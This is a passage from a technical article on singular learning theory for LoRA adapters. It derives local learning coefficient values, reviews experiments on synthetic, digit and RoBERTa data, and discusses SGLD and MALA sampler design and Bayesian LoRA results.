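For a square layer with m = d, the minimum falls at j equal to half of r − ρ, rounded either way, and the formula becomes

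λ = ½ [ ρ(2d − ρ) + (d − ρ)(r − ρ) − ⌊(r − ρ)²/4⌋ ]

The first term is the dimension of the surface of rank-ρ matrices. Each of those dimensions contributes 1/2 to λ, as in a regular model. The other two terms come from the r − ρ ranks that the update doesn't use. With m = d = 768 and r = 8, the adapter has 12,288 entries, so half the parameter count is 6,144. The formula gives:

| Update rank ρ | From the ranks in use | From the unused ranks | λ |
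|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,064 | 3,064 |
| 2 | 1,534 | 2,293.5 | 3,827.5 |
| 4 | 3,064 | 1,526 | 4,590 |
| 6 | 4,590 | 761.5 | 5,351.5 |
| 8 | 6,112 | 0 | 6,112 |

At ρ = 8, the value is 32 below half the parameter count because the gauge symmetry gives 64 directions that don't affect the update, and each would otherwise contribute 1/2. An adapter that has learned nothing still has a λ of about 3,000, since most changes to its weights would produce a nonzero update and raise the loss.

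### From the starting point to a full-rank update

The Aoyagi–Watanabe formula gives the smallest LLC among the pairs (A, B) whose product is the true update. A training run is at one particular pair, whose LLC can be slightly higher. LoRA training normally starts with a random A of rank r and B = 0. We assume that the target is the base model's outputs, which makes this starting point an exact minimum, and that C detects every update of rank r or less.

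Near its initial value, A has linearly independent rows, so the size of BA lies between two positive constant multiples of the size of B. The loss is therefore comparable to ‖B‖², which is a sum of mr squares, and the entries of A have no effect once B is zero. Each entry of B contributes 1/2 to λ and each entry of A contributes 0, so λ = mr/2 = 3,072. The lower value in the table, 3,064, is for the point where A and B are both zero.

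The same reasoning covers later checkpoints at which A still has rank r and B has rank ρ. Changes to B move the update in mr independent directions, as before. Changes to A move it only within the ρ-dimensional column space of B, and changes to B already account for all but ρ(d − r) of those directions. The total gives

λ = ½ [ mr + ρ(d − r) ]

or 3,072 at ρ = 0, 4,592 at ρ = 4 and 6,112 at ρ = 8. Each additional rank adds 380. The adapter LLC can therefore double during fine-tuning merely because the update fills its rank. Any task that uses all eight ranks leads to the same 6,112, whether the model has learned to translate or to give dangerous advice, provided the data can detect all the relevant changes.

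The size of the increase depends on the layer's shape. A transformer's feedforward block typically has one matrix that expands the activations and another that contracts them. With widths of 768 and 3,072 and r = 8, the same formula gives:

| Adapted matrix | Half the adapter's entries | λ at the start | λ at ρ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 inputs, 768 outputs | 6,144 | 3,072 | 6,112 |
| 768 inputs, 3,072 outputs | 15,360 | 12,288 | 15,328 |
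| 3,072 inputs, 768 outputs | 15,360 | 3,072 | 15,328 |

The adapters for the two feedforward matrices have the same number of entries and the same final λ. But λ rises by a quarter for the expanding matrix and fivefold for the contracting one, because B starts at zero and has four times as many entries for the expanding matrix.

One needs to know ρ to compare an estimate with any of these values. The same problem arises in reduced-rank regression. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) points out that the complexity penalty for choosing a rank there depends on the rank one is trying to find.

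For a trained adapter, ρ is an idealization. Random noise in training makes it very unlikely that any of the r largest singular values of BA is exactly zero, so the exact rank is nearly always r, but many of these values can be small. In *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026), single training steps on GPT-2 Small changed the adapted weights along nearly as many directions as the adapter allows, but a few directions dominated with the common AdamW optimizer. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 with reinforcement learning. In the high-rank runs whose accuracy collapsed, a few directions dominated the learned updates, which used only a small fraction of the nominal rank. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, the stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values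 divided by the largest squared singular value) grew much more slowly than the nominal rank across several tasks and models.

The soft rank shows how small singular values affect an estimate. Suppose that the loss has curvature 1 in every entry of the 768-by-768 matrix W, that the rows of A are orthonormal, and that all eight singular values of BA equal σ. Each singular value then adds d − r = 760 directions with curvature σ². With γ/τ = 10⁻⁴, the soft rank is approximately

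3,072 + 3,040 · σ² / (σ² + 10⁻⁴)

The estimate is 3,102 at σ = 0.001, 4,592 at σ = 0.01 and 6,082 at σ = 0.1, while the true λ is 6,112 in all three cases. As the update grows during training, the estimate can therefore rise smoothly from 3,072 to 6,112, even though the exact LLC reached 6,112 as soon as every singular value was nonzero. A larger τ shifts the rise to an earlier checkpoint.

### When the data miss some changes

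If the kernel of C contains differences that the adapter can make, more adapter settings fit the data equally well, and the reduced-rank value becomes an upper bound. For any C, K is at most a constant multiple of ‖S‖², and *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Hirose, 2023) states that a loss that is smaller everywhere can't have a larger exponent.

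Ferry and colleagues illustrate the degenerate case with a 2-by-2 layer and a rank-1 adapter. The true factors are A₀ = (1, 0) and B₀ = (1, 0)ᵀ, so the true update has a 1 in its top-left entry and zeros elsewhere. For nearby factors A = (a₁, a₂) and B = (b₁, b₂)ᵀ, write u = a₁b₁ − 1. The difference from the true update has u and b₁a₂ in its top row, and b₂a₁ and b₂a₂ in its bottom row. The value of λ depends on which of these entries the data can detect:

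| Entries the data miss | Loss near the true factors, up to constant factors | λ | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | u² + a₂² + b₂² | 3/2 | 1 |
| Top right | u² + b₂² | 1 | 1 |
| Top right and bottom left | u² + a₂²b₂² | 1 | 2 |

When every entry is detectable, three combinations of the four weights affect the loss quadratically and the fourth, the gauge direction, doesn't affect it, so λ = 3/2. If the top-right entry is undetectable, a₂ no longer affects the loss when b₂ = 0, because the only other entry containing a₂ is b₂a₂. This lowers λ by 1/2, to 1.

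Hiding the bottom-left entry as well doesn't lower λ any further. Neither a₂ nor b₂ now has a first-order effect, but their product must still be near zero to fit the bottom-right entry. The loss term a₂²b₂² has an exponent of 1/2 with multiplicity 2, and u contributes another 1/2, so λ is 1. A soft-rank calculation at the true factors would give at most 1/2, because only u has any curvature.

Such blind spots can arise even when the task has no special property. In the last case, one arises if some examples activate only the layer's first input and affect the answer only through its first output, while the rest activate only the second input and affect the answer only through the second output. No example then tests the connection from the first input to the second output, or from the second input to the first output.

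The general result splits the LLC in the same way:

λ = s/2 + λ_res

Here s is the number of independent directions in which the detectable part of the update changes to first order, and λ_res is the exponent of the residual singularity, the part of the loss that remains after removing those directions. In the example, the pair (s, λ_res) is (3, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1/2).

At points where A, B and BA all have rank ρ, s equals ρ(m + d − ρ) − κ, where κ counts the first-order changes to the update that the data miss. Computing λ_res exactly can be hard, but Ferry and colleagues prove bounds on the total:

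½ [ ρ(m + d − ρ) − κ ] ≤ λ ≤ λ_AW − κ/4

where λ_AW is the Aoyagi–Watanabe value. The κ/4 appears because a change that the data miss to first order can still have a second-order effect on the update. The loss then rises as the fourth power, which contributes at most 1/4 instead of 1/2. For the 768-by-768 layer with r = ρ = 8, the surface of possible updates has 12,224 dimensions. If the data missed half of them, λ would be between 3,056 and 4,584 instead of 6,112.

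When ρ is less than r, part of the residual comes from the adapter itself. Removing the directions associated with the learned update leaves a smaller adapter of rank r − ρ whose target is zero. If every weight change is detectable from the data, this smaller adapter's exponent is the contribution of the unused ranks in the first table.

### When another solution determines the global value

The LLC describes the neighbourhood of one solution. Watanabe's formulas for a whole model use the global learning coefficient, which Lau and colleagues describe as the smallest LLC among the global minima. If two minima have the same LLC, the one with the larger multiplicity dominates, because its low-loss region is larger by a power of log(1/ε).

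Gauge symmetry narrows the search for an adapter's dominant point to points where A, B and BA all have the same rank. Gauge changes leave the LLC unchanged, and repeating them can bring A and B arbitrarily close to such a point, where the LLC is never higher. For example, LoRA training starts with B = 0, so shrinking A towards zero doesn't change the update. λ stays at 3,072 as A shrinks, then drops to 3,064 at the limit, where both matrices are zero.

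If the data miss some changes, the dominant solution can even have a different update from the true one. Ferry and colleagues construct an example with a 3-by-3 layer, r = 2 and a true update of rank 1, the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 0 and 0. The data can't distinguish it from a three-parameter family of other matrices, but the adapter can express only those of rank 2 or less. These form three intersecting surfaces:

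- At the true update, two of the surfaces cross, and the point has λ = 3 with multiplicity 2.
- At the diagonal matrix with entries 1/2, −1/2 and 0, all three cross. This point also has λ = 3, but with multiplicity 3.

The second point therefore sets the global value, although both updates make the same predictions. With a million examples, the second point's additional multiplicity lowers the free energy by only log log n, or about 2.6, while the term λ log n is about 41 at both points.

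For an estimator with a Gaussian pull towards w*, the relevant value is the one at w*, as long as the draws stay nearby. If they drift to a more degenerate solution with the same loss, the estimate mixes contributions from the neighbourhoods of both solutions.

### Three experiments

Ferry and colleagues estimated λ in three settings of increasing realism. They mainly used a Langevin sampler that accepts or rejects each proposed step, and compared several estimators, including some that combine a range of temperatures. In each setting they also computed the value of λ expected from a quadratic approximation of the loss. This value plays the same role as the soft rank.

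#### Synthetic regression

The first experiment was designed so that the theory's assumptions hold. The researchers used a ReLU network with random, frozen weights, eight inputs and four hidden layers of 12 units each. They computed Φ at each hidden layer for 2,000 random input vectors, then generated targets directly from the linear model, using a known update and noise of variance 1.

In one setting, the true update and the adapter both had rank 2. The Aoyagi–Watanabe formula gives 18 for the first layer, which has 12 rows and 8 columns, and 22 for the others. Every estimator agreed with the quadratic prediction, but the estimates were below the formula's values. The gap grew with depth, as one would expect if fewer changes in deeper layers are detectable from the data.

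In the other setting, the true update had rank 1 and the adapter had rank 8. The formula gives 33 for the first layer and 44 for the others. The estimates were again below these values but far above the quadratic prediction. This is the paper's clearest evidence for the residual term, since counting curved directions omits most of what the seven unused ranks contribute.

#### Rotated digits

The second experiment used real data and actual fine-tuning. Ferry and colleagues pretrained two small networks to predict the value of a handwritten digit from an upright 8 by 8 pixel image. They then adapted each network to images rotated by 25 degrees, using 500 images, 50 per digit. One network had four hidden layers of 24 units, and the other was a two-block transformer that took each image as eight rows. They placed a rank-8 adapter on one matrix at a time and froze everything else.

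All the estimates were far below the reduced-rank value. In the first network, they decreased from the first hidden layer to the fourth, where C also had its largest kernel. In the transformer, the eigenvalues of C fell over many orders of magnitude without a clear cut-off, so some changes were only very weakly detectable from the data. The estimates matched the quadratic prediction except in the first layer of the first network and the first block of the transformer.

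The small dataset can't explain all of the shortfall. With 500 images and one output each, at most 500 directions can have curvature, which caps the quadratic contribution at 250. The formula exceeds this cap for the first hidden layer, where it gives 320, but it gives only 160 for each of the other three. The estimates for those three layers were also low, even though 160 is within the cap, so the structure of C must be responsible for much of the gap.

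#### RoBERTa

The third experiment used RoBERTa base, a language model with 12 layers and a hidden size of 768, on the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark (STS-B), in which people scored sentence pairs from 0 to 5 for similarity of meaning. Ferry and colleagues selected 512 training pairs, half of them below the median score. They joined each pair into one text with a masked word between the sentences, and defined the model's output as the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No" at the masked position. They fitted this output to the human score, converted to a logit scale.

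They adapted one query or value projection at a time, with r = 8. These matrices help determine what each position in the text attends to and what information it receives. The researchers fitted the linear approximation instead of fine-tuning the full network, so the experiment tests the geometry of C in a pretrained transformer but not whether linearization is accurate.

The reduced-rank value for each projection is 6,112, but every estimate was below 256. The estimates varied strongly between layers, as did C, whose eigenvalues fell more slowly in the earlier layers. The quadratic approximation didn't account for all the results.

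The two numbers differ so much because the sample size limits how many directions can have curvature. The training loss depends on the adapter only through 512 outputs. At the fitted weights, at most 512 independent directions change those outputs to first order, so at most 512 directions have curvature, and together they contribute at most 256. The remaining directions, more than 11,000, have no curvature. A single row of the adapted matrix has 768 entries, so some nonzero change to that row alone has no first-order effect on any of the 512 outputs. That change has rank 1, so it violates the condition for the reduced-rank formula.

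The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether 6,112 would be right with much more data. By the same argument, the condition can't hold at r = ρ = 8 with fewer than 12,288 output numbers, because matrices with only 16 nonzero rows have rank at most 16 and 12,288 free entries. The prediction formula also shows that 512 examples are too few for the asymptotic theory to apply at λ = 6,112, since λ/n would be about 12.

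Language-model losses usually have a much higher cap. The model outputs a probability distribution for each predicted token, with one fewer free log-odds than there are tokens in the vocabulary, so a few long texts can supply more than 12,288 output numbers. Small probe sets can have a much lower cap. If the model answers each of 300 questions through a single yes-or-no logit, the curved directions can contribute at most 150, however large the adapter is. An estimate near such a cap mainly reflects the size of the probe set.

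### Limits of the theory

The theorems assume a single output, one adapted layer, a target that the adapter can match exactly, and a network that is exactly linear in W. Fine-tuning a language model usually violates all four.

The restriction to one layer matters because LoRA normally adapts dozens of matrices at once. Hirose states that exponents add if the loss is a sum of terms with separate weights. By the rule for comparing losses, the sum of the reduced-rank values is therefore still an upper bound. For adapters with r = ρ = 8 on the query and value projections of all 12 RoBERTa layers, the sum is 24 × 6,112 = 146,688. The true value can be much lower if changes in different layers have the same effect on the output. Ferry and colleagues leave this interaction as an open problem.

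Real fine-tuning data also rarely come from an adapter of the assumed form. The KL loss avoids this problem because its target is the checkpoint's own predictions. With this loss, the relevant ρ is the rank of the checkpoint's current update.

Linearization is the most serious assumption. In the digit experiment, Ferry and colleagues compared the actual change in the network's output with the change that the linear approximation predicts. The error was small early in fine-tuning but grew steadily, at different rates in different layers, until it was about as large as the change itself. They conclude that the theory describes the geometry near the pretrained model and shouldn't be used to model the whole fine-tuning run.

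Other work also suggests that linearity can't be taken for granted. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, note that earlier experiments found linearity in some fine-tuning tasks and not in others. They prove, for squared-error loss, that penalizing distance from the pretrained weights limits the gap between the fine-tuned network and its linear approximation. However, a very strong penalty can prevent the model from learning the task well. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails* treats the linear regime as an idealized special case and analyses LoRA training without assuming it.

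For an LLC at a trained checkpoint, however, the approximation need not extend back to the base model. One can expand the KL loss around the checkpoint and compute the curvature with respect to W there instead of at the pretrained weights. If this curvature is positive for every nonzero difference of rank r + ρ or less, the loss close to the checkpoint lies between two multiples of ‖S‖². The reduced-rank formulas then hold for any number of outputs, without exact linearity. The sampler still has to stay where the expansion is accurate.

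No such shortcut exists when some weight changes have no first-order effect on the model's outputs on the data. In the linear model, such a change has no effect at all. In the real network, it may alter the output in proportion to the square of its size, so the loss rises as the fourth power. That direction would contribute 1/4 to the LLC, where the linear theory gives 0. With thousands of such directions, the true value could be far above the linear prediction.

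## Building a sampler for adapter weights

Comparing an adapter with the theoretical values requires samples from the localized posterior over A and B. The basic sampler takes about a dozen lines of code, but its Gaussian pull towards w* makes the estimate depend on how training split the update between A and B, even though the split doesn't affect the model.

### The procedure

The following pseudocode applies SGLD to a trained adapter:

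```
Inputs: base model, trained factors A* and B*, training data,
        step size η, inverse temperature τ, localization strength γ,
        total steps T, burn-in T0, recording interval k

 1  Freeze every base weight and switch off dropout.
 2  Copy A* and B* into A and B, in 32-bit precision.
 3  For t = 1, ..., T:
 4      Draw a minibatch from the gradient stream.
 5      Compute the gradients G_A and G_B of its average loss.
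 6      A ← A − (η/2)·[τ·G_A + γ·(A − A*)] + √η · Gaussian noise
 7      B ← B − (η/2)·[τ·G_B + γ·(B − B*)] + √η · Gaussian noise
 8      If t > T0 and k divides t:
 9          Draw a minibatch E from the recording stream.
10          Record loss(A, B; E) − loss(A*, B*; E).
11  Return τ × the average of the recorded differences.
```

If the model has several adapters, lines 6 and 7 update all of them at once. Freezing the base weights restricts the volume to adapter settings, as the definition of the adapter LLC requires.

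Dropout randomly zeroes some activations during training, and LoRA implementations often apply it to the adapter's input. With dropout on, the loss would vary even if the weights stayed fixed, and the chain would sample the posterior of a noisier model.

The 32-bit copies matter because single steps are tiny. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values near 0.1 are about 0.0005 apart. With the step size of Lau and colleagues, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.00014, so rounding would cancel about nine in ten random moves of a weight near 0.1. The frozen weights can stay in 16 bits, but BA should stay separate from them during sampling, because rounding would otherwise erase small changes to the update.

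Starting the chain at w* puts it in the right region from the first step. The early draws are too close to w* and their losses are too low, so the burn-in discards them.

The recording stream uses the same training data as the gradient stream, but draws its minibatches independently. A gradient step lowers the loss on its own minibatch more than on other data. Recording that loss after the step would make the estimate too low by about (η/2)τ²v, where v is the variance of the minibatch gradient summed over the sampled weights. With the settings of Lau and colleagues, v = 0.1 gives an error of about 5. Hitchcock and Hoogland avoid this bias by recording each minibatch's loss before the step.

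Line 10 evaluates both sets of weights on the same minibatch, which takes an extra forward pass but removes a large source of error. Suppose the losses of individual examples have a standard deviation of 1. If the loss at w* came from one separate minibatch of 500 examples, its standard error would be 0.045. After multiplying by τ = 72,000, the resulting error in the estimate would be about 3,200.

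Lines 6 and 7 omit weight decay, momentum and gradient clipping, which are common in ordinary fine-tuning. Clipping or normalizing the gradient without adjusting the noise can change the distribution being sampled, even when the gradients are exact (Sahin, Kaya and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning*).

### How the pull breaks the gauge symmetry

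Replacing (A, B) by (gA, Bg⁻¹) changes neither the loss nor the true LLC. But the sampler's penalty for moving away from (A*, B*) depends on the squared distance ‖A − A*‖² + ‖B − B*‖², which only rotations and reflections g preserve. If g doubles A and halves B, a 1 percent change to A is twice as long and its penalty is four times as large.

The sampler needs a pull in the gauge directions. Since g can stretch A without limit, the set of equivalent pairs is infinitely large, and a chain without this pull could drift through it forever.

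The effect is easiest to see with one parameter in each factor and the loss K = ½(ba − 1)². At any minimum, the loss curves in only one direction, with curvature a² + b². The other direction is the gauge direction. With τ = γ = 100, the soft rank is

½ · (a² + b²) / (a² + b² + 1)

This is 0.333 at a = b = 1 and 0.495 at a = 10, b = 0.1, although the update is 1 and the true λ is 1/2 in both cases.

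The LoRA scale s = α/r acts in a similar way. With the scale included, the loss is ½(s·ba − 1)² and the curvature is s²(a² + b²). Many users keep α fixed when they change the rank. With α = 16, the scale is 2 at rank 8 and 1/4 at rank 64:

| Scale α/r | a | b | Curvature | Soft rank | True λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.333 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 | 0.495 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 4 | 0.400 | 1/2 |
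| 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 1/2 |

All four rows describe the same update, so comparing ranks at fixed α would show a difference per direction that comes only from the scale.

A larger τ/γ shrinks these differences in the one-parameter example, and at τ/γ = 10,000 all four soft ranks exceed 0.499. A real network, however, probably has other directions near the new threshold, since Ji and colleagues found no gap in the curvature spectrum of Pythia-1B.

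The discrepancy can be large in a full-sized adapter. In the 768-by-768 example from the previous section, the rows of A were orthonormal, and the soft rank was 4,592 when all eight singular values of BA were 0.01. Rescaling the factors so that A and B have equal norms raises the soft rank to 6,052.

LoRA's initialization creates such an imbalance because A starts random and B starts at zero. Under gradient descent with very small steps and no weight decay, AAᵀ − BᵀB stays constant, so the imbalance persists. (Adam doesn't preserve this quantity exactly.) Two runs that learn the same update from differently scaled initial values of A can therefore have different LLC estimates.

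Bayesian methods for LoRA can break the symmetry in a similar way. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) does so deliberately by fitting a Gaussian distribution with a diagonal covariance to the factors. Such a distribution can't be invariant under the full gauge symmetry, so fitting it selects a particular basis for the r rank directions. The method then prunes the directions that appear irrelevant. For LLC estimation, this dependence on the basis only adds error.

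### Remedies and their costs

We can remove the scale α/r by multiplying both factors by √(α/r) and setting the scale to 1. This leaves the model unchanged and gives a soft rank of 0.333 in all three rows of the table where a = b.

The imbalance between the factors is harder to deal with. The table shows the soft rank in the one-parameter example under four possible remedies, again with τ = γ:

| Remedy | a = b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 | Main cost |
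|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.495 | |
| Balance the factors before sampling | 0.333 | 0.333 | Can change the LLC if BA has rank below r |
| Apply the pull to relative changes | 0.333 | 0.333 | Fails when B is near zero |
| Precondition the steps | 0.333 | 0.495 | Improves exploration but keeps the same pull |
| Sample the product BA | 0.250 | 0.250 | Changes the quantity and complicates the code |

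**Balancing.** We can compute the singular value decomposition BA = UΣVᵀ and replace the factors by B = UΣ^½ and A = Σ^½Vᵀ. We can do this using the small factors, without forming the full matrix, and it takes negligible compute compared with a training step. If BA has rank r, the balanced pair is unique up to rotations and reflections, which do not affect the pull, so the estimate depends only on the update. *LoRA-Muon* (2026), which proposes an optimizer for adapters, includes a simpler form of rebalancing that multiplies one factor by a number c and divides the other by c.

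Balancing works less well near the start of fine-tuning. If the singular values in the 768-by-768 example were 10⁻⁶, the soft rank would be about 61 after balancing and 3,072 for the original factors, while the true λ is 6,112. When BA has rank below r, the balanced pair may not be gauge-equivalent to the trained one. At the start of training, for example, BA = 0 and the balanced pair would be A = B = 0, where every curvature is zero and λ is 3,064, compared with 3,072 at the original pair.

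**Rescaling the pull.** Instead of changing the factors, we can change how the pull measures distance. Writing δA = A − A* and δB = B − B*, the penalty

(γ/2) · { tr[δAᵀ (A\*A\*ᵀ)⁻¹ δA] + tr[δB (B\*ᵀB\*)⁻¹ δBᵀ] }

has the same value for gauge-equivalent pairs. It requires only the inverses of two r-by-r matrices. But if B* has a very small singular value, the pull becomes very strong in some directions and forces the sampler to take tiny steps. At B* = 0, the second inverse doesn't exist. The new γ also has different units, so published values for the ordinary pull don't carry over.

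**Preconditioning.** A preconditioned sampler multiplies the whole drift, including the pull, by a positive matrix P and gives the noise covariance ηP:

w_{t+1} = w_t − (η/2) P [τ∇L_B(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*)] + √η P^½ ξ_t

If P is constant, the chain has the same long-run distribution as plain SGLD in the limit of small steps, so preconditioning can't remove the effect of the pull, though it helps the chain explore when weights have very different scales. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) reports that with proper preconditioning, estimates in ReLU networks didn't change when the weights were rescaled without affecting the output. This is expected when the loss constrains the weights much more strongly than the pull does, but the result may not hold for an adapter with many directions near γ/τ.

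**Sampling the product.** The last option is to sample the update BA itself and apply the pull to ‖BA − B\*A\*‖. The sampler then has to move on the curved surface of low-rank matrices, because sampling A and B with this pull would leave the gauge directions unrestrained. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes optimizers that handle similar constraints by writing the update as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns. One of them, SteLLA, restores the constraint after each step by an operation called retraction. A sampler could do the same, but it would also have to account for volume on the surface.

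Sampling the product would measure a different quantity from the adapter LLC. If every change to the product changes the model's predictions on the data, the exponent is half the surface's dimension at every point, including the zero update. In the 768-by-768 example, it would always be 6,112 and would not increase from 3,072 during fine-tuning. Some researchers might prefer this, but the reduced-rank formulas for A and B would no longer apply.

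For an adapter whose update uses its full rank, the best first choice is to absorb the scale α/r and balance the factors. Every checkpoint in a comparison should be treated the same way, and reporting the original norms of A and B would help others interpret the estimates.

### Comparing samplers

The best evidence on sampler accuracy comes from small networks and from models whose LLC is known. In 2024, Furman and Lau compared SGLD with Metropolis-adjusted Langevin (MALA) on a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons and ten outputs. MALA proposes a Langevin step, then accepts or rejects it based on the full-data loss and the pull, which corrects the error from finite steps. Across datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, the two samplers gave almost the same estimates, and SGLD was much faster on the larger datasets. Like Lau and colleagues, they also found that estimates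 for large deep linear networks agreed closely with theory. However, they compared estimates at randomly chosen minima with the smallest LLC among all the minima, which may be lower than the true LLC at the chosen ones.

The 2025 benchmark by Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity by generating minima whose own LLC is known. They tested networks in four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. The smallest class had 2 to 10 layers of width 50 to 500, and the largest had 2 to 40 layers of width 500 to 3,000. For each sampler and setting, they used 100 learning problems, a million training examples, minibatches of 500 and one chain of 50,000 steps, discarding the first 45,000.

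The tests covered plain SGLD and two versions that adapt the step size of each weight. RMSProp-SGLD keeps a running average vᵢ of the squared gradient for weight i and uses the step size η/(√vᵢ + a), where a is a small constant. Adam-SGLD also replaces the current gradient with a running average of the gradient. The table summarizes the results. The most degenerate minima have the lowest possible LLC, and generic minima are typically less degenerate.

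| Sampler | Most degenerate minima, 100K to 100M parameters | Generic minima, up to about 10K parameters | If the step size is too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Accurate on average only at step sizes where many chains diverge | Accurate | Can return plausible but wrong values |
| RMSProp-SGLD | Accurate over a wider range of step sizes | Too high, with low variance | Fails abruptly, with huge or undefined values |
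| Adam-SGLD | Accurate over a wider range of step sizes | Too high, with low variance | Degrades gradually |

The advantage of the adaptive samplers was less clear at 100,000 parameters than at 1 or 10 million, and narrower at 100 million than at 10 million. The adaptive samplers also ranked networks correctly by LLC over a wider range of step sizes, including some too small to give accurate individual values. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates at generic minima. Computing the true LLC at these minima was infeasible for larger networks, so it's unknown whether the bias persists in them. On the small networks, two samplers that use momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT, performed best across both types of minimum.

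In a four-layer attention-only transformer, RMSProp-SGLD gave more consistent LLC curves over training than SGLD, with fewer spikes in the loss. The true LLC values are unknown, so this comparison tested only stability.

A LoRA adapter resembles a two-layer linear network and has the same gauge symmetry, so the benchmark is relevant, but it leaves out two important features of adapters. Each test network had layers of equal width, whereas an adapter has a narrow middle of width r. The networks were also well balanced. Hitchcock and Hoogland varied the weights without changing the LLC by applying random gauge transformations, but they kept the singular values between 0.61 and 1.65 for numerical stability, so the benchmark doesn't test factors as unbalanced as those LoRA produces early in training.

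RMSProp only partly corrects such an imbalance. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, plain SGLD adds equal noise to both weights, so the noise relative to the weight's size is 100 times larger for b. The gradient for b is also 100 times larger than the gradient for a, so RMSProp makes b's step size 100 times smaller and its noise 10 times smaller. This leaves the relative noise 10 times larger in b than in a. Dividing the step size by the squared gradient instead would make the relative noise equal in both weights.

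An adaptive P also introduces bias. P depends on recent gradients, and thus on the weights, so the chain needs a correction term to keep the same long-run distribution. The version in the benchmark has no such term. Freezing the averages vᵢ after the burn-in makes P constant, so the correction is no longer needed.

Ferry and colleagues sampled adapter weights with MALA, using a Gauss–Newton preconditioner computed at the starting point. The preconditioner approximates the curvature of the loss from the first derivatives of the model's outputs. Unlike RMSProp, it accounts for relationships between weights, so the chain can take long steps in the gauge directions and short ones where the loss rises steeply. They ran four independent sets of 12 chains, with inverse temperatures from a tenth to ten times the usual 1/log n. In some runs, neighbouring chains could exchange states. They also ran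 SGLD for comparison, but the estimates in their main figures all come from MALA.

Computation and memory limit MALA to small problems. Each proposal requires the loss and gradient over the whole dataset. The benchmark's 50,000 SGLD steps process 25 million examples, as many as 25 MALA steps would on a dataset of a million. A full preconditioner matrix for one RoBERTa projection with r = 8 has 12,288 rows and columns and takes 0.6 GB. For the 16.8 million adapter weights of the 7-billion-parameter example, it would take 1.1 petabytes. If the model has only a few hundred outputs on the data, one can store their derivatives instead, which take 25 MB for the 512 outputs in the RoBERTa experiment.

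RMSProp-SGLD is therefore the best default for adapters in large models, mainly because its failures are easy to detect. Repeating a few estimates with plain SGLD would help reveal bias from the adaptive step sizes. MALA is most useful as a reference on a small dataset.

### Evidence from Bayesian LoRA

Much of the practical experience with distributions over adapters in language models comes from work on Bayesian LoRA. Most Bayesian LoRA methods fit a simple distribution instead of running a sampler, and *BaRA* (2026) explains that they differ mainly in which parts of the adapter they treat as random.

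Laplace-LoRA, one of the methods in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, fits a Gaussian around the trained adapter using the curvature there. Like the soft rank, it relies on a quadratic approximation that can miss most of what unused ranks contribute, so it isn't a safe substitute for sampling when ρ is below r.

*BLoB* (2024) treats only A as random because an approximate posterior over all the LoRA weights can significantly hinder convergence. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) treats both A and B as random and adds a learned transformation because a purely Gaussian distribution may be too restrictive.

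*Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer to sampling. It records the LoRA weights of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 as stochastic gradient descent moves around a solution, then fits a Gaussian to them. But the learning rate and minibatch noise determine how far the weights spread, so the fitted Gaussian doesn't correspond to a chosen τ and γ.

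Sahin and colleagues ran Langevin-style chains on rank-8 adapters in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. They trained on 4,957 multiple-choice science questions from OpenBookQA for 5,000 AdamW updates, with minibatches of four. After each update, they added Gaussian noise to the 32-bit LoRA weights. They then measured the difference between the minibatch gradients and the full-data gradient. These errors appeared heavy-tailed, with occasional values far above the typical size, and their average size increased with distance from the final weights. Gradients may therefore also become less reliable as an adapter chain moves away from w*.

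To limit the effect of outliers, they developed a robust sampler, RA-LMC. In its practical version, it takes the geometric median of three single-example gradients, then adds a fourth gradient's difference from that median, clipped to a maximum length. On the OpenBookQA test questions, its predictions were better than those from a chain using ordinary minibatch gradients. Negative log-likelihood penalizes confident wrong answers, so lower is better:

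| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA training | 91.4% | 0.617 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 91.4% | 0.293 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 91.9% | 0.317 |
| Langevin chain with ordinary gradients | 86.7% | 0.370 |
| RA-LMC | 92.1% | 0.264 |

These chains were much colder than an ordinary posterior. Sahin and colleagues multiplied the standard Langevin noise by 10⁻⁵, a factor they chose by validation performance. With plain gradient steps, this would correspond to τ = 10¹⁰, about two million times the ordinary posterior's value of 4,957. AdamW rescales the gradients, so the comparison is only approximate, but the draws must have stayed very close to an ordinary training run. The chains' success therefore doesn't show that a chain can explore an adapter's posterior at the temperatures used for LLC estimation.

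Good predictions are also weak evidence of accurate sampling. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's logits by one fitted number and involves no distribution over weights, had a better likelihood than both Laplace-LoRA and the ordinary Langevin chain. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* found it competitive on a standard test of calibration, and found that the methods' results converged on another dataset as the training set grew. An LLC estimate, however, depends on the average rise in loss across thousands of directions, most of which may have little effect on test predictions.

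## Setting step size, temperature, localization and chain length

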